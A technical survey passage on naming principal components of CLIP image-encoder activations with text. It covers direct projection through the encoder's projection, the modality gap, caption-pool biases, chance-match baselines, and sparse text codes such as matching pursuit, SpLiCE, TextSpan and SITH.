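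They also compared four measures of image similarity, averaging the results over 13 image collections. The scores are mean average precision, which is high when images of the same kind come first in the search results.

| How the images are compared | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|
| With the original projection | 46.3 | 54.3 |
| Without any projection | 48.4 | 55.5 |
| With a projection that stretches all its directions equally | 49.0 | 56.0 |
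| With the middle band only | 52.8 | 60.7 |

Skipping the projection gave better results than using it, so the projection must distort the similarities between images. For captioning components, the original P is still a more sensible default than the middle band alone. Captioning a direction compares images with text, and CLIP's training optimises the original projections for that comparison. Magistri and colleagues found that their modified projections made it harder to find images from text. Reporting how much of each component lies in each band would be useful, and it takes only the weights and the component. A label deserves more suspicion when most of w comes from the top directions.

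### How well direct projection predicts the output

Dreyer and colleagues ran the most direct test of direct projection in CLIP. They used the class token after the last layer of ViT-L/14, where there are no later layers to skip. Their directions came from a sparse autoencoder with 30,000 features that they had trained on ImageNet. (They compared these features with neurons and principal components too, but in a separate experiment about the variety of concepts.)

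The test used 50 images from each of 100 ImageNet classes. For each image, the researchers ranked the active features by how much each was supposed to raise the similarity between the image and its class name. They then set the top ten features to zero one after another and recorded the similarity after each step. If the ranking is good, the similarity falls quickly and the area under its curve is small.

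Random rankings scored between 25 and 26. Ranking the features by direct projection (the cosine similarity between the projected feature and the class name) gave 20.0, and a gradient-based ranking reached 16.8 in one version of the test. Direct projection therefore achieved a little over 60% of the gradient-based ranking's improvement over random rankings.

The formula behind the gradient method helps to explain the gap. Let p be the projected direction of a feature, e the image embedding, t the class name's embedding and a the feature's activation. Assuming again that β is negligible, the contribution of the feature is approximately

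$$a\,k\,\big[\cos(p,t)-\cos(e,t)\cos(e,p)\big]$$

where k is a positive factor that depends on the lengths of the vectors involved. Direct projection keeps only cos(p, t). It leaves out how strongly the feature is active, and it leaves out the correction after the minus sign.

The correction is needed because CLIP compares directions. If p already points in much the same direction as e, adding more of p lengthens the embedding but barely changes its direction. With cos(p, t) = 0.2, cos(e, t) = 0.25 and cos(e, p) = 0.8, the bracket is 0.2 − 0.2 = 0, so strengthening the feature wouldn't bring the image any closer to the caption, even though the feature resembles the caption.

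Most of the gap in the deletion test seems to come from the missing activation, since multiplying the direct-projection score by the activation performed about as well as the gradient method. The multiplied score often did worse than the gradient method in a related test that set every feature to zero, then restored them in order of estimated importance, so the correction probably matters more in that test.

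That makes the result less of a problem for captions, because a caption is supposed to describe a component over a whole collection of images, so there is no single activation to include. In a variant of the experiment closer to this situation, the researchers estimated each feature's importance from 500 random images instead of images of the class in question. The methods that depended on those reference images got much worse, and plain direct projection performed best.

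The test still provides little evidence about whether the nearest caption is a good name. It measured how well cos(p, t) predicts the effect on one given text, the class name, not which of thousands of texts fits a feature best. It also used sparse-autoencoder features, of which several are active in any image and most are zero, whereas every image has a score on every principal component.

### Earlier layers

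At an earlier layer, direct projection has a more serious problem, because the rest of the network still acts on the component. The residual stream does carry v forward, but what each later attention or MLP part adds to the stream depends on what it reads there. Suppose that only two such parts remain and that, for small changes, they respond to v with A₁v and A₂v. The change that reaches the exit is then

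$$(I+A_2)(I+A_1)v = v + A_1v + A_2v + A_2A_1v$$

Direct projection keeps v and drops the other terms. After layer 12 of ViT-L/14, 24 parts remain, so the same expansion has 2²⁴ terms, or nearly 17 million. Many are presumably tiny, but if a later layer adds −v in response to v, the direction is cancelled before the output, and direct projection will still give it a caption.

There is some evidence that the dropped terms are the important ones. Nearly all of the direct effect that Gandelsman and colleagues measured came from the last four attention layers, so what earlier layers write into the class token probably affects classification mainly through later ones. A component of the class token at layer 12 consists of this early-layer output. Projecting it directly would capture only its direct effect, which seems to matter least.

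The class token may also contain less for a caption to describe in the middle layers. *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* (2025) fitted linear classifiers to each layer of CLIP ViT-L/14 on ImageNet. In the middle layers, the classifiers were less accurate on the class token than on ordinary patch tokens. They became more accurate on the class token only in the final layers.

A failed attempt to label sparse-autoencoder features is consistent with this, though the only account is an informal one in an online discussion. The researcher had trained an autoencoder on the class token at a later layer of a large CLIP model. Many of its features looked meaningful from the images that activated them most, including ones for tennis and mushrooms. He mapped the features' directions directly into the joint space and compared them with "A photo of a {label}." for the ImageNet classes. He reported that this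 "did not work at all", but he had spent less than a day on it.

The skipped computation is only one possible cause. The class names offered no good label for some features, such as one for Italian things and another for rain. He also started with the encoder directions, which are used to measure how much of a feature is present. These can differ from the decoder directions, which the features add to the activation. (A principal component uses the same vector for both.) He remembered trying the decoder directions too, without good results. The attempt was too short to settle whether the method fails, but it shows that recognisable images don't guarantee a sensible caption.

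A better way to carry an early component into the image-text space would be to include the effect of the later layers. One can add a small multiple of v to the class token at the chosen layer, run the rest of the encoder and measure how the image embedding changes. The change will differ from image to image, so one needs to average it over many images. If the individual changes point in very different directions, the component has no single meaning at the output. Dreyer and colleagues state that their gradient method can be applied at any layer, but they tested it only on the last.

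### Patch tokens

Direct projection is unreliable for patch tokens, even after the last layer. CLIP's training compares only the class token's embedding with text, so nothing forces the final patch vectors to line up with captions. In *TraceCLIP*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured this mismatch on COCO, a collection of photographs with labelled boxes around objects. They passed the final patch vectors through the last normalisation and P, averaged the resulting vectors inside each box, and picked the category name with the highest cosine similarity to that average.

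This gave the right category for only 11.3% of the boxes with ViT-B/16 and 8.7% with ViT-L/14. The patches inside a box were on average slightly less similar to the object's name than the patches outside it. For comparison, the researchers instead projected what each patch contributes to the class token through the last layer's attention heads. Accuracy rose to 43.1% and 47.1%, and the patches inside the box matched the name clearly better than those outside.

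In the last layer of ViT-L/14, the information gets lost when the model adds the attention output to the patch's existing residual stream. The attention output alone identified 37.9% of the boxes and the sum identified 9.9%, so words that fit the attention output evidently don't fit the sum. The MLP that follows was not the main cause, since replacing its output with an average over all patches left accuracy at 8.7%.

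Principal component analysis might reduce the mismatch with text. Liu and colleagues compared whole activations with text, so part of the mismatch could come from content that all patches share, which centring would remove. They didn't test whether directions of variation match captions any better. Until someone does, the contributions to the class token are a safer source of patch-level components to caption, though their usefulness also depends on depth. Contributions from the fourth-last layer still identified 35.8% of the boxes in ViT-L/14, but only 7.9% in ViT-B/16.

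## Ranking the captions: the modality gap, the caption pool and chance matches

Once a component has become a vector w in the joint space, nearest-caption retrieval takes one dot product per caption. A caption with embedding t gets the score

$$\mathrm{score}(t) = w\cdot t, \qquad \|t\| = 1$$

and the k captions with the highest scores become the label. The length of w doesn't affect the order, so the ranking is the same as with cosine similarity. The caption embeddings do need to have length 1, though. CLIP's text encoder produces embeddings of varying length, and a longer one gets a more extreme score at the same angle. According to *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP*, the longest embeddings in COCO belong to odd captions such as "I am not sure what this image is". Without the rescaling, such captions would turn up too often.

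### What the modality gap does to a direction

The double-ellipsoid paper describes the image embeddings and the text embeddings as two hollow, tilted ellipsoids, neither centred on the origin. They are so far apart that in ViT-B/32 a linear classifier can separate every COCO image from every COCO caption using two of the 512 coordinates. A photograph and a fitting caption therefore always differ in ways unrelated to their content.

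For a principal component, half of this problem has already gone. A component describes differences between images, so the image mean cancels out. The text mean is still present in every caption. If m is the mean of all the caption embeddings in the pool and t̃ = t − m is what distinguishes one caption from the rest, then

$$w\cdot t = w\cdot m + w\cdot\tilde{t}$$

The first term is the same for every caption, so subtracting the mean text embedding from all of them changes their scores but not their ranking. If w · m is 0.05 for one component, 0.05 is added to every caption's score, and for another component the same term might be −0.05. Raw cosine similarities are therefore a poor way to compare how well two components match their labels.

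Many implementations of mean subtraction then rescale the vectors t̃ to length 1, and this can change the ranking. Suppose a common caption has w · t̃ = 0.080 and ‖t̃‖ = 0.61, while an unusual one has 0.095 and 0.81. Before rescaling, the unusual caption is ahead. Afterwards the scores are 0.131 and 0.117, and the common one is ahead. The lengths differ because

$$\|\tilde{t}\|^2 = 1 + \|m\|^2 - 2\,t\cdot m$$

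so captions that resemble the average text have short deviations from it. Rescaling removes the advantage of unusual captions, at the price of magnifying whatever noise there is in the deviations of very ordinary ones.

It isn't obvious which version gives better labels. In *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails*, Sato, Kiyama and colleagues (2026) found that centring images and texts separately raised classification accuracy on some datasets and lowered it on others. They classified whole images, so the result may not hold for directions. Reporting both rankings takes little extra work, and a label that changes completely between them is not very reliable.

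Moving w across the gap to place it among the texts is a mistake. Let g be the image mean minus the text mean. Moving a vector by −αg adds −α(g · t) to the score of caption t, which favours some captions over others whatever the vector represents. In their main experiment, Sato and colleagues moved images and texts towards each other in ViT-B/32 until the two means coincided, and measured classification on ten datasets. In all ten, the classes with the largest values of −g · t tended to receive the most predictions, with an average rank correlation of 0.74.

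At the correction strength with the lowest accuracy, 33,804 predictions went from right to wrong. On average, 67% of these new errors went to five classes per dataset. Subtracting the bias from the scores recovered part of the lost accuracy in most cases, which is good evidence that the bias helped cause the loss. The problem could be worse for a component than for an image, because a component's length is arbitrary. If w is short compared with the shift, nearly every component will get the same captions.

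### The part of a component that text can express

*Hide and Seek* (2026) sets out the simplest model under which captions and image-side directions would be comparable. In this model, a photograph of a dog has the embedding μ_img + V_dog, and the text "an image of a dog" has the embedding μ_text + V_dog. Subtracting μ_img from the first and μ_text from the second leaves the same vector, V_dog.

In real embeddings, the image and text distributions differ by more than their means. Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings*, trained sparse autoencoders on the output embeddings of six models, including CLIP ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14, with a small added training term that encourages an image and its caption to activate the same features. Most features were active for both images and texts, but a few very strong ones were active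 for only one of the two. Removing these one-sided features nearly merged the image and text distributions, whereas shifting the means together left them clearly apart.

Images and texts could still mostly be matched after the removal. The paper's measure of lost recall was 0.02 for ViT-L/14, but a non-negligible 0.125 for ViT-B/32. The autoencoder for ViT-L/14 also reproduced only 79% of the variance, so the finding provides little evidence about the remaining fifth. Still, some variation between images seems to have no counterpart in text. Dhimoïla and colleagues give badly cropped pictures as an example.

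A component about cropping would get a label all the same. To see how, split w into a part w_T that lies among the caption deviations t̃ and a part w_⊥ perpendicular to all of them. Then

$$w\cdot\tilde{t} = w_T\cdot\tilde{t}$$

and w_⊥ has no influence on the ranking. If w_⊥ makes up 99% of the squared length of w, and the remaining 1% happens to point towards horses, the captions will be about horses, in exactly the same order as for a pure horse direction. The only difference is that the scores lie ten times closer together.

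With thousands of captions, hardly any direction is exactly perpendicular to all the deviations, but many will be nearly so. A useful check is the standard deviation of the cosine similarities over the pool,

$$\frac{\sqrt{w^{\top} C_T\, w}}{\|w\|}$$

where C_T is the covariance matrix of the caption embeddings. If this is much smaller than for other components, the label describes a small part of the direction.

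Researchers also dispute whether CLIP's similarities between images can be trusted. This matters here because components come from differences between images, while labels come from comparing images with text. *Cross the Gap* (2025) points out that CLIP's training rewards only comparisons between images and text. Two images can be equally close to a text and lie anywhere on a sphere around it, so training doesn't directly fix the distance between them. The same is true of two texts around an image. Magistri and colleagues start from the same idea in their work on the projection matrices.

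*Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP* replies that every image has to fit many texts at once. In a space with d dimensions, put the embeddings of d captions into the rows of a matrix X_T, and let S hold their similarities to all the images. If the rows of X_I are the image embeddings, then

$$S = X_T X_I^{\top}, \qquad X_I^{\top} = X_T^{-1} S$$

The similarities to text determine the image embeddings completely, and with them all the similarities between images. (The paper claims that d different captions are always enough for the inverse to exist. In fact they have to be linearly independent, but that is easy to arrange.)

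This is a good argument against complete freedom. It implies that every direction affects the match with some text, but not that the effect is large. If the captions hardly vary along some direction, two images can be far apart along it and still have nearly the same similarities to every caption. Inverting X_T would then turn small errors in S into large errors in X_I. CLIP's training never gets S exactly right, so images can still differ in ways that text barely constrains.

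The experimental evidence in the dispute comes from tests on pictures of cats and dogs. ViT-B/16 finds pictures of the right animal almost perfectly when the query is text (a retrieval score of 99.3), but scores 87.1 when the query is another picture. Supporters of the misalignment hypothesis had taken such results as evidence for it. The 2026 reply reports that DINOv2, which learns from images alone, scored 81.8 on the same test with picture queries. The reply suggests that the task is ambiguous, because a picture of a dog on a sofa resembles a picture of a cat on a sofa.

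In the same paper, projecting onto the principal components of class names raised ViT-L/14's average image-retrieval score from 53.7 to 61.3. But on a set of driving pictures, it lowered the score by 2.3 points for retrieval by weather and by 1.0 point for retrieval by time of day. The researchers concede that their experiments don't strictly disprove the misalignment hypothesis. The dispute hardly matters for captioning, because both sides accept that image embeddings vary a good deal in ways that object names don't capture. A component could consist largely of such variation.

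### The choice of captions

The problem in that experiment was the list of texts, since weather is easy to describe in words. A pool of class names is clean and easy to read, but it contains almost only objects. If a component separates rainy scenes from dry ones, the nearest class name may well be "umbrella", and a reader would think the component represents an object.

Descriptions written by a language model can cover weather, places, textures and moods, but their coverage depends on the prompt and on what the model tends to produce. Even the pool that Gandelsman and colleagues used for attention heads may have lacked some of the right words. Captions from the web also cover brands, film titles and celebrities, and they resemble CLIP's training text, but they include boilerplate and file names. Single words can cover a whole dictionary, but many are ambiguous, and CLIP learned mostly from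 longer texts.

Long captions can also rank first without showing which part of them matched. Suppose a caption mentions a dog, a red sofa and a window, and its embedding is roughly an equal mixture of three perpendicular directions, one for each object. Its cosine similarity with a pure dog direction is then 1/√3, or about 0.58. The caption "a dog" would easily score higher, but if it isn't in the pool, the long caption may come first, and the reader can't tell from the list which of the three objects was responsible. Embedding and scoring each part of the caption separately usually helps.

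*CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) holds that CLIP treats text much like an unordered collection of words when it compares text with images. A caption about a red cube and a blue sphere may therefore score about as high as one with the colours swapped. This makes a single caption weak evidence that a component represents a relation such as "a man behind a horse". A component may also contain a real mixture, as in the earlier food-and-indoors example. Describing a component with several captions at once is a separate technique.

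Mixing short and long texts in one pool creates a subtler bias. *Closing the Modality Gap for Mixed Modality Search* (2025) subtracts one mean from search queries and another from documents, each estimated from about 10,000 texts, because queries tend to be short and documents long. It computes a third mean for one dataset with particularly short queries. If single words and full sentences have different means m₁ and m₂, the scores in each group include a different constant, w · m₁ or w · m₂. If these constants differ by 0.03 and scores vary by about 0.03 within each group, sentences could fill the top ten just because they are longer. Subtracting a single mean from the whole pool leaves the order unchanged. Avoiding the bias requires subtracting a separate mean from each group or using only texts of similar length.

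Finally, some captions are close to almost everything. The double-ellipsoid paper calls an embedding's average cosine similarity to all the others its conformity. On COCO, conformity has a correlation of 0.9998 with similarity to the mean embedding. This is close to a mathematical identity, because the average of v · t over all t equals the dot product of v and the average t. Images of scenes that could be found anywhere have higher conformity than images of distinctive ones, and the same holds for captions. The paper's explanation is that a common scene fits many of the texts treated as wrong matches in a training batch, so a position near the mean, with moderate similarity to all of them, keeps the loss low.

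For a centred component, these generic captions fall in the middle of the ranking, because a caption near the mean has a short deviation t̃ and its score stays close to w · m. Unusual captions have long deviations and tend to end up at both ends of the ranking. If the lists are full of strange captions, rescaling the deviations is worth trying.

A simple way to find captions that match too many components is to count how often each one appears. With 1,000 components, two poles each, ten captions per pole and a pool of 5,000, a caption would appear four times on average. One that appears 100 times is weak evidence about any particular component. Another option is a scoring rule that lowers the scores of texts with many close neighbours. Sato and colleagues tried one called CSLS on their shifted embeddings. It roughly halved the loss of accuracy, but predictions still tended to concentrate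 on a few classes.

### How good a match chance can produce

Even a random direction gets a list of captions, so a similarity score means little unless we know how high a score can be by chance.

The simplest case is one where caption embeddings point evenly in all directions (an isotropic distribution). The cosine similarity between a random direction and any one caption then averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√d, and is close to normally distributed. For d = 768 the standard deviation is about 0.036. The largest of N independent normal values lies roughly √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the mean, so the best caption out of N has a similarity of about

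$$\cos_{\max} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{d}}$$

This gives 0.15 for 5,000 captions and 0.17 for 100,000. The formula slightly overestimates the score for pools of this size, and a more exact calculation gives 0.13 and 0.16. Making the pool 20 times larger therefore raises the score of the best chance match only a little, but the match may look much more apt to a reader because there are more texts it could come from. Dividing by the standard deviation of the scores doesn't solve the problem, because even for a meaningless direction, the top caption in a pool of 5,000 would typically be almost four standard deviations above the average.

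Actual captions are not isotropic. The double-ellipsoid paper reports a ratio of mean to spread of 1.03 for text in ViT-B/32, so the common mean accounts for about half of the average squared length. The paper also illustrates the effect of an off-centre mean with 1,000 random vectors of 512 numbers each. When the vectors are centred on the origin, the average cosine similarity between two of them is about 0. Centring them on (10, 5, 5, 0, 0, …) raises it to about 0.23, calculated from the lengths.

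For a random direction u, this common part adds the same amount, u · m, to every caption's score, so differences between scores come only from the rest of each embedding. That remainder varies a lot along some directions and very little along others, and many captions are near-copies of each other, so a pool of 100,000 may behave like a much smaller one. Some of these effects raise the best similarity and others lower it. The isotropic formula is useful as a warning, but the baseline for a given model and pool has to be measured.

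A quick way to measure chance matches is to draw perhaps 1,000 random directions, rank the captions for each, and record the best score. It is better to draw these directions in the residual stream, at the components' layer, and map them into the joint space the same way as the components. Directions drawn uniformly in the joint space are not a fair comparison, because they have not passed through the projection matrix P, which stretches some directions more than others.

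A stricter baseline uses random mixtures of the leading components. If the first 50 components match captions no better than unit vectors built from those 50 with random weights, the subspace may well be meaningful, but the axes chosen by principal component analysis are no closer to language than any others in it. This matters when naming individual axes, and it can't be determined from the components' scores alone.

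If a component's best caption has a similarity of 0.16 and 95% of the random mixtures stay below 0.18, the caption is no evidence that the component means anything, however sensible it sounds. The low score may also just mean that the pool lacks the right text. About 50 of 1,000 meaningless components would exceed the 95% level by chance, so anyone labelling a whole layer needs a higher threshold. It also helps to read some of the captions for random directions, because people are quick to find a theme in any ten captions.

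### An early attempt to write the captions

Retrieval always returns fluent captions, because a person or a language model wrote them beforehand. Failures are much easier to notice when a method generates new text from a principal component. *Describing Sets of Images with Textual-PCA* (Hupert, Schwartz and Wolf, 2022) tried this on output embeddings, not the residual stream. It used both CLIP and BLIP, which matches images with text and can also write captions.

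The researchers computed the principal components for sets of images with a common theme and turned each one into a phrase with ZeroCap or MAGIC, two methods that steer the language model GPT-2 towards text that matches a given embedding. For a set of horse pictures, ZeroCap's phrases included "ponies" and "forest" but also "belgian", "palestinian" and "conference". MAGIC produced "white flowers". BLIP's own caption writer also failed, giving its default caption for every component. The researchers suspect that principal vectors are too unlike the single-image embeddings BLIP was trained on.

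A comparison in the same study supports this. Given the centres of image clusters instead of principal components, ZeroCap produced dull but correct captions for the same pictures, "horse" and "new horse". A cluster centre resembles an ordinary image embedding and a component doesn't, so the text generators were probably not at fault in general. Nearest-caption retrieval may suffer from the same mismatch, even though its captions are more grammatical.

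Hupert and colleagues then gave up on translating components and looked for phrases that behave like components. For each candidate phrase, they computed its match score with every image in the set and preferred phrases whose scores varied most. If the match score is a dot product and C is the covariance matrix of the image embeddings, with eigenvectors u_k and eigenvalues λ_k, this variance is

$$\mathrm{var}(t\cdot e) = t^{\top} C\, t = \sum_k \lambda_k\,(t\cdot u_k)^2$$

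Among all unit vectors t, the first principal component gives the maximum. Restricting t to the embeddings of real phrases gives the phrase that comes closest to that maximum. A second term penalised similarity to earlier phrases, replacing the requirement that principal components be at right angles to each other. For the horses, the method returned "horses", "riding", "jockey" and "saddle".

The study tested the phrases on 20 people. They saw a chart of how strongly one image matched each phrase and had to pick that image out of four, or say they couldn't tell.

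| Source of the phrases | Share of questions answered | Correct among those answered |
|---|---|---|
| Phrases chosen by variance | 98% | 83% |
| Principal components, written by ZeroCap | 25% | 33% |
| Principal components, written by MAGIC | 63% | 7% |

Guessing would give 25%, so the phrases from MAGIC were actively misleading. In another test, a small network predicted celebrities' labelled facial attributes from the match scores alone, and the gap nearly vanished. With BLIP, accuracy was 86.2% for the new phrases and about 84% for those from the principal components. Evidently, a set of phrases can preserve most of the information in the images even if a human reader learns almost nothing from it.

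The variance criterion's contribution is less clear. When Hupert and colleagues switched it off, the phrases were still meaningful, and their scores still varied more than the baselines' scores. Much of the improvement may come from BLIP's caption writer, which started from the average image and so stayed on topic.

The results were sensitive to the weight of the penalty on similarity. At 100 times the usual weight, the phrases for a set of churches began with "cathedral" but later included "floppy flags" and "gravel", and those for a set of cars included "kidney seller". Apparently, few relevant phrases are at right angles to one another. Principal component analysis requires every component to be at exact right angles to the others, so the later ones may be hard to name even with a perfect caption pool.

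## Describing a component with several captions instead of one

The first few captions in a ranking often paraphrase one another because they all resemble the same vector. If a component combines two ideas, the top ten captions may all describe the same one.

Suppose the joint space has three dimensions, a component has become w = (0.8, 0.6, 0), and the pool holds three texts:

| Text | Embedding | Similarity to w | Dot product with what "apple" leaves unexplained |
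|---|---|---|---|
| "apple" | (1, 0, 0) | 0.80 | 0 |
| "apples" | (0.96, 0, 0.28) | 0.77 | 0 |
| "red" | (0.20, 0.98, 0) | 0.75 | 0.59 |

The two nearest captions are "apple" and "apples". Their closest weighted sum to w is (0.8, 0, 0), which accounts for 64% of w's squared length. "Apple" alone gets equally close. Neither caption describes the red part of the component, although the pool includes a word for it.

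Matching pursuit, a method from signal processing, avoids this by looking for captions that explain what the earlier ones missed:

1. Start with the residual r = w.
2. Find the text t with the largest dot product r · t and add it to the description.
3. Compute new weights for all the texts chosen so far, so that their weighted sum ŵ comes as close to w as possible.
4. Set r = w − ŵ and return to step 2, until there are K texts or r is short enough.

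In the example, the method picks "apple" first, which leaves the residual (0, 0.6, 0). "Apples" can't reduce that residual, so the method picks "red" second. It then recomputes the weights as about 0.68 for "apple" and 0.61 for "red", and with these weights the two captions reproduce w exactly. This version is called orthogonal matching pursuit because it recomputes the weights after each pick. The plain version would have left "apple" at 0.8.

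The result is a sparse text code, a description of a vector as a weighted sum of a few text embeddings. Unlike a ranked list, it comes with a measure of how much it leaves out. With the best weights, the residual is perpendicular to ŵ, so the explained share of the squared length is

$$\frac{\|\hat w\|^2}{\|w\|^2} = \cos^2(w,\hat w)$$

When a component and its description have a cosine similarity of 0.6, the captions account for only 36% of the component's squared length.

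### Why the weights should be positive

This procedure allows negative weights, which can make a description very misleading. In the three-dimensional example, "apple" minus "apples" is (0.04, 0, −0.28). Multiplying by about 3.5 gives the direction (0.14, 0, −0.99), whose cosine similarity to "apple" is only 0.14. A code with negative weights would describe this direction perfectly as 3.5 × "apple" − 3.5 × "apples", but anyone reading the two words would conclude that it is about apples.

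SpLiCE, a method that Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues published in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings* (2024), rules this out. It describes CLIP's output embeddings, one image at a time, as a sum of a few concepts whose weights can't be negative. For a target vector w and texts t_i, one looks for weights c_i that solve

$$\min_{c\,\ge\,0}\ \Big\|\,w-\sum_i c_i t_i\Big\|^2 \quad\text{with few non-zero } c_i$$

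Each concept in the description then has to be present in the vector to some degree, and two near-synonyms can no longer cancel.

Requiring positive weights also means that the two poles need separate codes, which may use entirely different texts. If weights could be negative, the code for −w would be the code for w with every sign reversed. Separate codes seem right for a principal component, because its two ends may be unrelated.

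Positive weights require centred text embeddings. Raw caption embeddings lie mostly on the same side of the origin as their mean m, and so does every positive sum of them. No such sum can reproduce a component w that points the other way (w · m < 0). SpLiCE therefore subtracts the text mean from the captions and the image mean from the image embedding. For a principal component, only the first subtraction makes sense, because the image mean already cancels in a difference between activations.

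Its pool contains the 10,000 most common single words and 5,000 most common two-word phrases from LAION captions, minus any text whose similarity to another exceeds 0.9. Removing near-duplicates is an easy remedy for paraphrases, even with ordinary nearest-caption retrieval, but it can also remove useful distinctions. *From Weights to Concepts* gives the example of "cherry red" and "scarlet red". If the pool keeps only one of them, it can't be used to distinguish between directions for the two shades.

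### TextSpan: texts for everything a head does

SpLiCE and matching pursuit describe one vector. TextSpan, the earlier method that Gandelsman and colleagues used to label attention heads in 2023, looks for texts that describe many vectors at once. These vectors are one head's contributions to the embeddings of thousands of images. Like the method that Hupert and colleagues applied to whole image embeddings, TextSpan first picks the text whose match scores vary most, but it adds two refinements. Before the search, it projects every text embedding onto the space in which the head's outputs lie. If a text describes something that never appears in those outputs, its embedding becomes very short, and its dot products with the outputs barely vary. After each choice, TextSpan removes the chosen direction from the head's outputs and from the remaining text embeddings. This leaves little of the embedding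 of any paraphrase of the chosen text, so a paraphrase is unlikely to be chosen next.

The captions for a specialised head tend to describe different values of one property. For one head in layer 23, they include "Image with six subjects", "Image with four people" and "An image of the number 3". For another, in layer 21, they describe photographs from Arizona, Alberta and Rio de Janeiro. It takes several captions to see that the first head has to do with counting and the second with places.

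The pool of captions contributed to this clarity. Gandelsman and colleagues started with general image descriptions from ChatGPT, then asked it for more examples of patterns they had noticed, such as colours. Adding many colour captions helps describe a colour head, but it also makes a colour caption more likely to turn up for a head that does something else.

The accuracy test is also less demanding than it sounds. ViT-L/14 divides its 1,024 numbers among 16 heads per layer, so a head's outputs can vary in at most 64 dimensions. Sixty independent directions span nearly all of that space, whatever their captions, so it isn't surprising that projecting every head onto 60 descriptions preserved most of the ImageNet accuracy. It is better evidence that the ChatGPT sentences gave higher accuracy than common English words or random vectors at every size from 10 to 60 texts per head, which suggests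 they pick out useful directions with fewer texts than chance would.

TextSpan can't label an individual principal component, because one fixed vector has no variance. One can still check whether the texts it chooses for a head describe the same thing as that head's principal components.

### The first principal component of a head

In *ResiDual Transformer Alignment with Spectral Decomposition*, Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025) asked this about the heads of ViT-L from OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP. They first measured how many dimensions each head's outputs occupy, using 80,000 ImageNet images. One estimate is the number of principal components needed to explain 99% of the variance. The other, TwoNN, also works for data on a curved surface, where principal component analysis needs more directions than the data has independent ways to vary. The values below are averages over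 the heads in each layer, with layers numbered from 0 to 23.

| Layer | Components for 99% of the variance | TwoNN estimate | Variance explained by the first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.4 | 20.2 | 50% |
| 6 | 51.8 | 24.9 | 25% |
| 12 | 60.9 | 30.3 | 16% |
| 18 | 62.0 | 26.2 | 9% |
| 23 | 60.2 | 19.1 | 9% |

The paper describes the heads as low-dimensional, which is true compared with the 1,024 dimensions of the residual stream, but by the linear measure the late heads use almost all of their 64 dimensions. For the last layer, the estimate that allows for curvature is less than a third of the linear one. If the outputs do lie on a curved surface, a straight axis such as a principal component can't follow a single meaning from one end to the other, which is a problem for any label attached to it.

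For the comparison itself, Basile and colleagues took the heads in the last four layers, where TextSpan had found specialised roles. They used orthogonal matching pursuit to choose five texts for each head's first principal component, and TextSpan to choose five for the whole head, both from the ChatGPT pool. They then compared the two sets with

$$Z = \frac{|\,\mathrm{sim}-\mu\,|}{\sigma}$$

where sim is the cosine similarity between the sets, μ is the average similarity between TextSpan's choices and the entire pool, and σ is the corresponding standard deviation. A large Z is supposed to mean that the two methods agree on a theme.

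Basile and colleagues conclude that a specialised head's role can be traced to a few principal components. This conclusion does not cover heads without a recognisable role, such as the one in layer 20 whose descriptions range from Spain to a preschool teacher. Those heads have no common theme that could appear in both lists, so captions for a component look most reliable in heads where the TextSpan descriptions were already clear.

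Some of the agreement also results from how TextSpan chooses texts. The variance it maximises is a sum over the head's principal components, λ_k (t · u_k)², so texts close to the first component have an advantage. Suppose the first component holds 10% of a head's variance and the other 63 share the rest equally. A text perpendicular to the first component then captures about 1.4% of the variance, and one with a cosine similarity of 0.4 to it captures about 2.8%. This advantage is limited, and the four remaining texts have to describe other directions, so the agreement is still some evidence of how a head's components are related. In a colour head, the later directions seem to be about colours as well.

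The score has two weaknesses. Because it uses an absolute value, two unusually dissimilar lists would also get a large Z, so one needs to check the sign of sim − μ as well. Standard orthogonal matching pursuit also allows negative weights, so a text can enter the list because it describes the opposite pole, and one can't tell from the list alone which texts those are.

### Singular vectors and the price of coherence

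SITH, the method in *From Weights to Concepts*, finds its directions without running any images through the model. An attention head decides how much to take from each token, and then multiplies what it has collected by a fixed matrix before adding it to the residual stream. A singular value decomposition splits that matrix into

$$W_{VO} = \sum_{i=1}^{64}\sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}$$

The head projects its input onto u_i, multiplies the resulting coefficient by σ_i and outputs v_i scaled by that product. The left singular vector u_i is therefore an input direction and the right singular vector v_i an output direction, rather than the two poles of one axis. In a colour head in layer 23, one pair has "orange" as its input direction and "purple" as its output direction, but this doesn't make orange and purple opposites. The opposite of the purple direction is −v_i, which the head outputs when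 its input extends along −u_i.

Singular vectors are also ranked differently from principal components. The singular value σ_i measures how strongly the head can write a direction, while a principal component's variance depends on how often and how differently the head does so across a set of images. A head may have a large σ_i for something that rarely appears in photographs.

To describe a singular vector, SITH uses a variant of matching pursuit with positive weights. The ordinary algorithm can return a set of texts that add up to the right vector but have nothing in common. COMP (Coherent Orthogonal Matching Pursuit) therefore gives a bonus to texts that resemble the ones it has already chosen. With S as the set of chosen texts, the score of a candidate is

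$$\mathrm{score}(t) = r\cdot t + \lambda\,\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S} t\cdot s$$

With λ = 0.3, a text that has a dot product of 0.10 with the residual and an average similarity of 0.6 to the earlier choices scores 0.28. A text with a dot product of 0.20 and a similarity of 0.1 scores 0.23, although it explains more of the residual. Because the residual shrinks with every step and the similarity bonus doesn't, later choices depend more and more on similarity.

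At its best, this produces a list of texts with a shared meaning. For a direction in layer 20, the five texts are "two girls", "doublepack", "two combatants", "comedy duos" and "two credit cards". The nearest caption alone would have suggested girls rather than pairs. Other lists have a less consistent theme. The texts for one input direction in layer 23 include "glass making" and "glass ingredient", but also "nanotherapeutics" and "vodka luges".

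The paper compared COMP with ordinary matching pursuit (with positive weights) and plain nearest-text retrieval on the right singular vectors of the last four layers of ViT-L/14. Each method chose 5, 10, 20 or 50 texts from ConceptNet, a database of 1.35 million words and phrases. The researchers measured fidelity as the cosine similarity between the vector and its reconstruction. They also asked the language model GPT-5-mini to rate the coherence of each set of texts from 1 to 5, where "vintage toaster" and "hiking" would get a 1 and "cat" and "feline fur" a 5.

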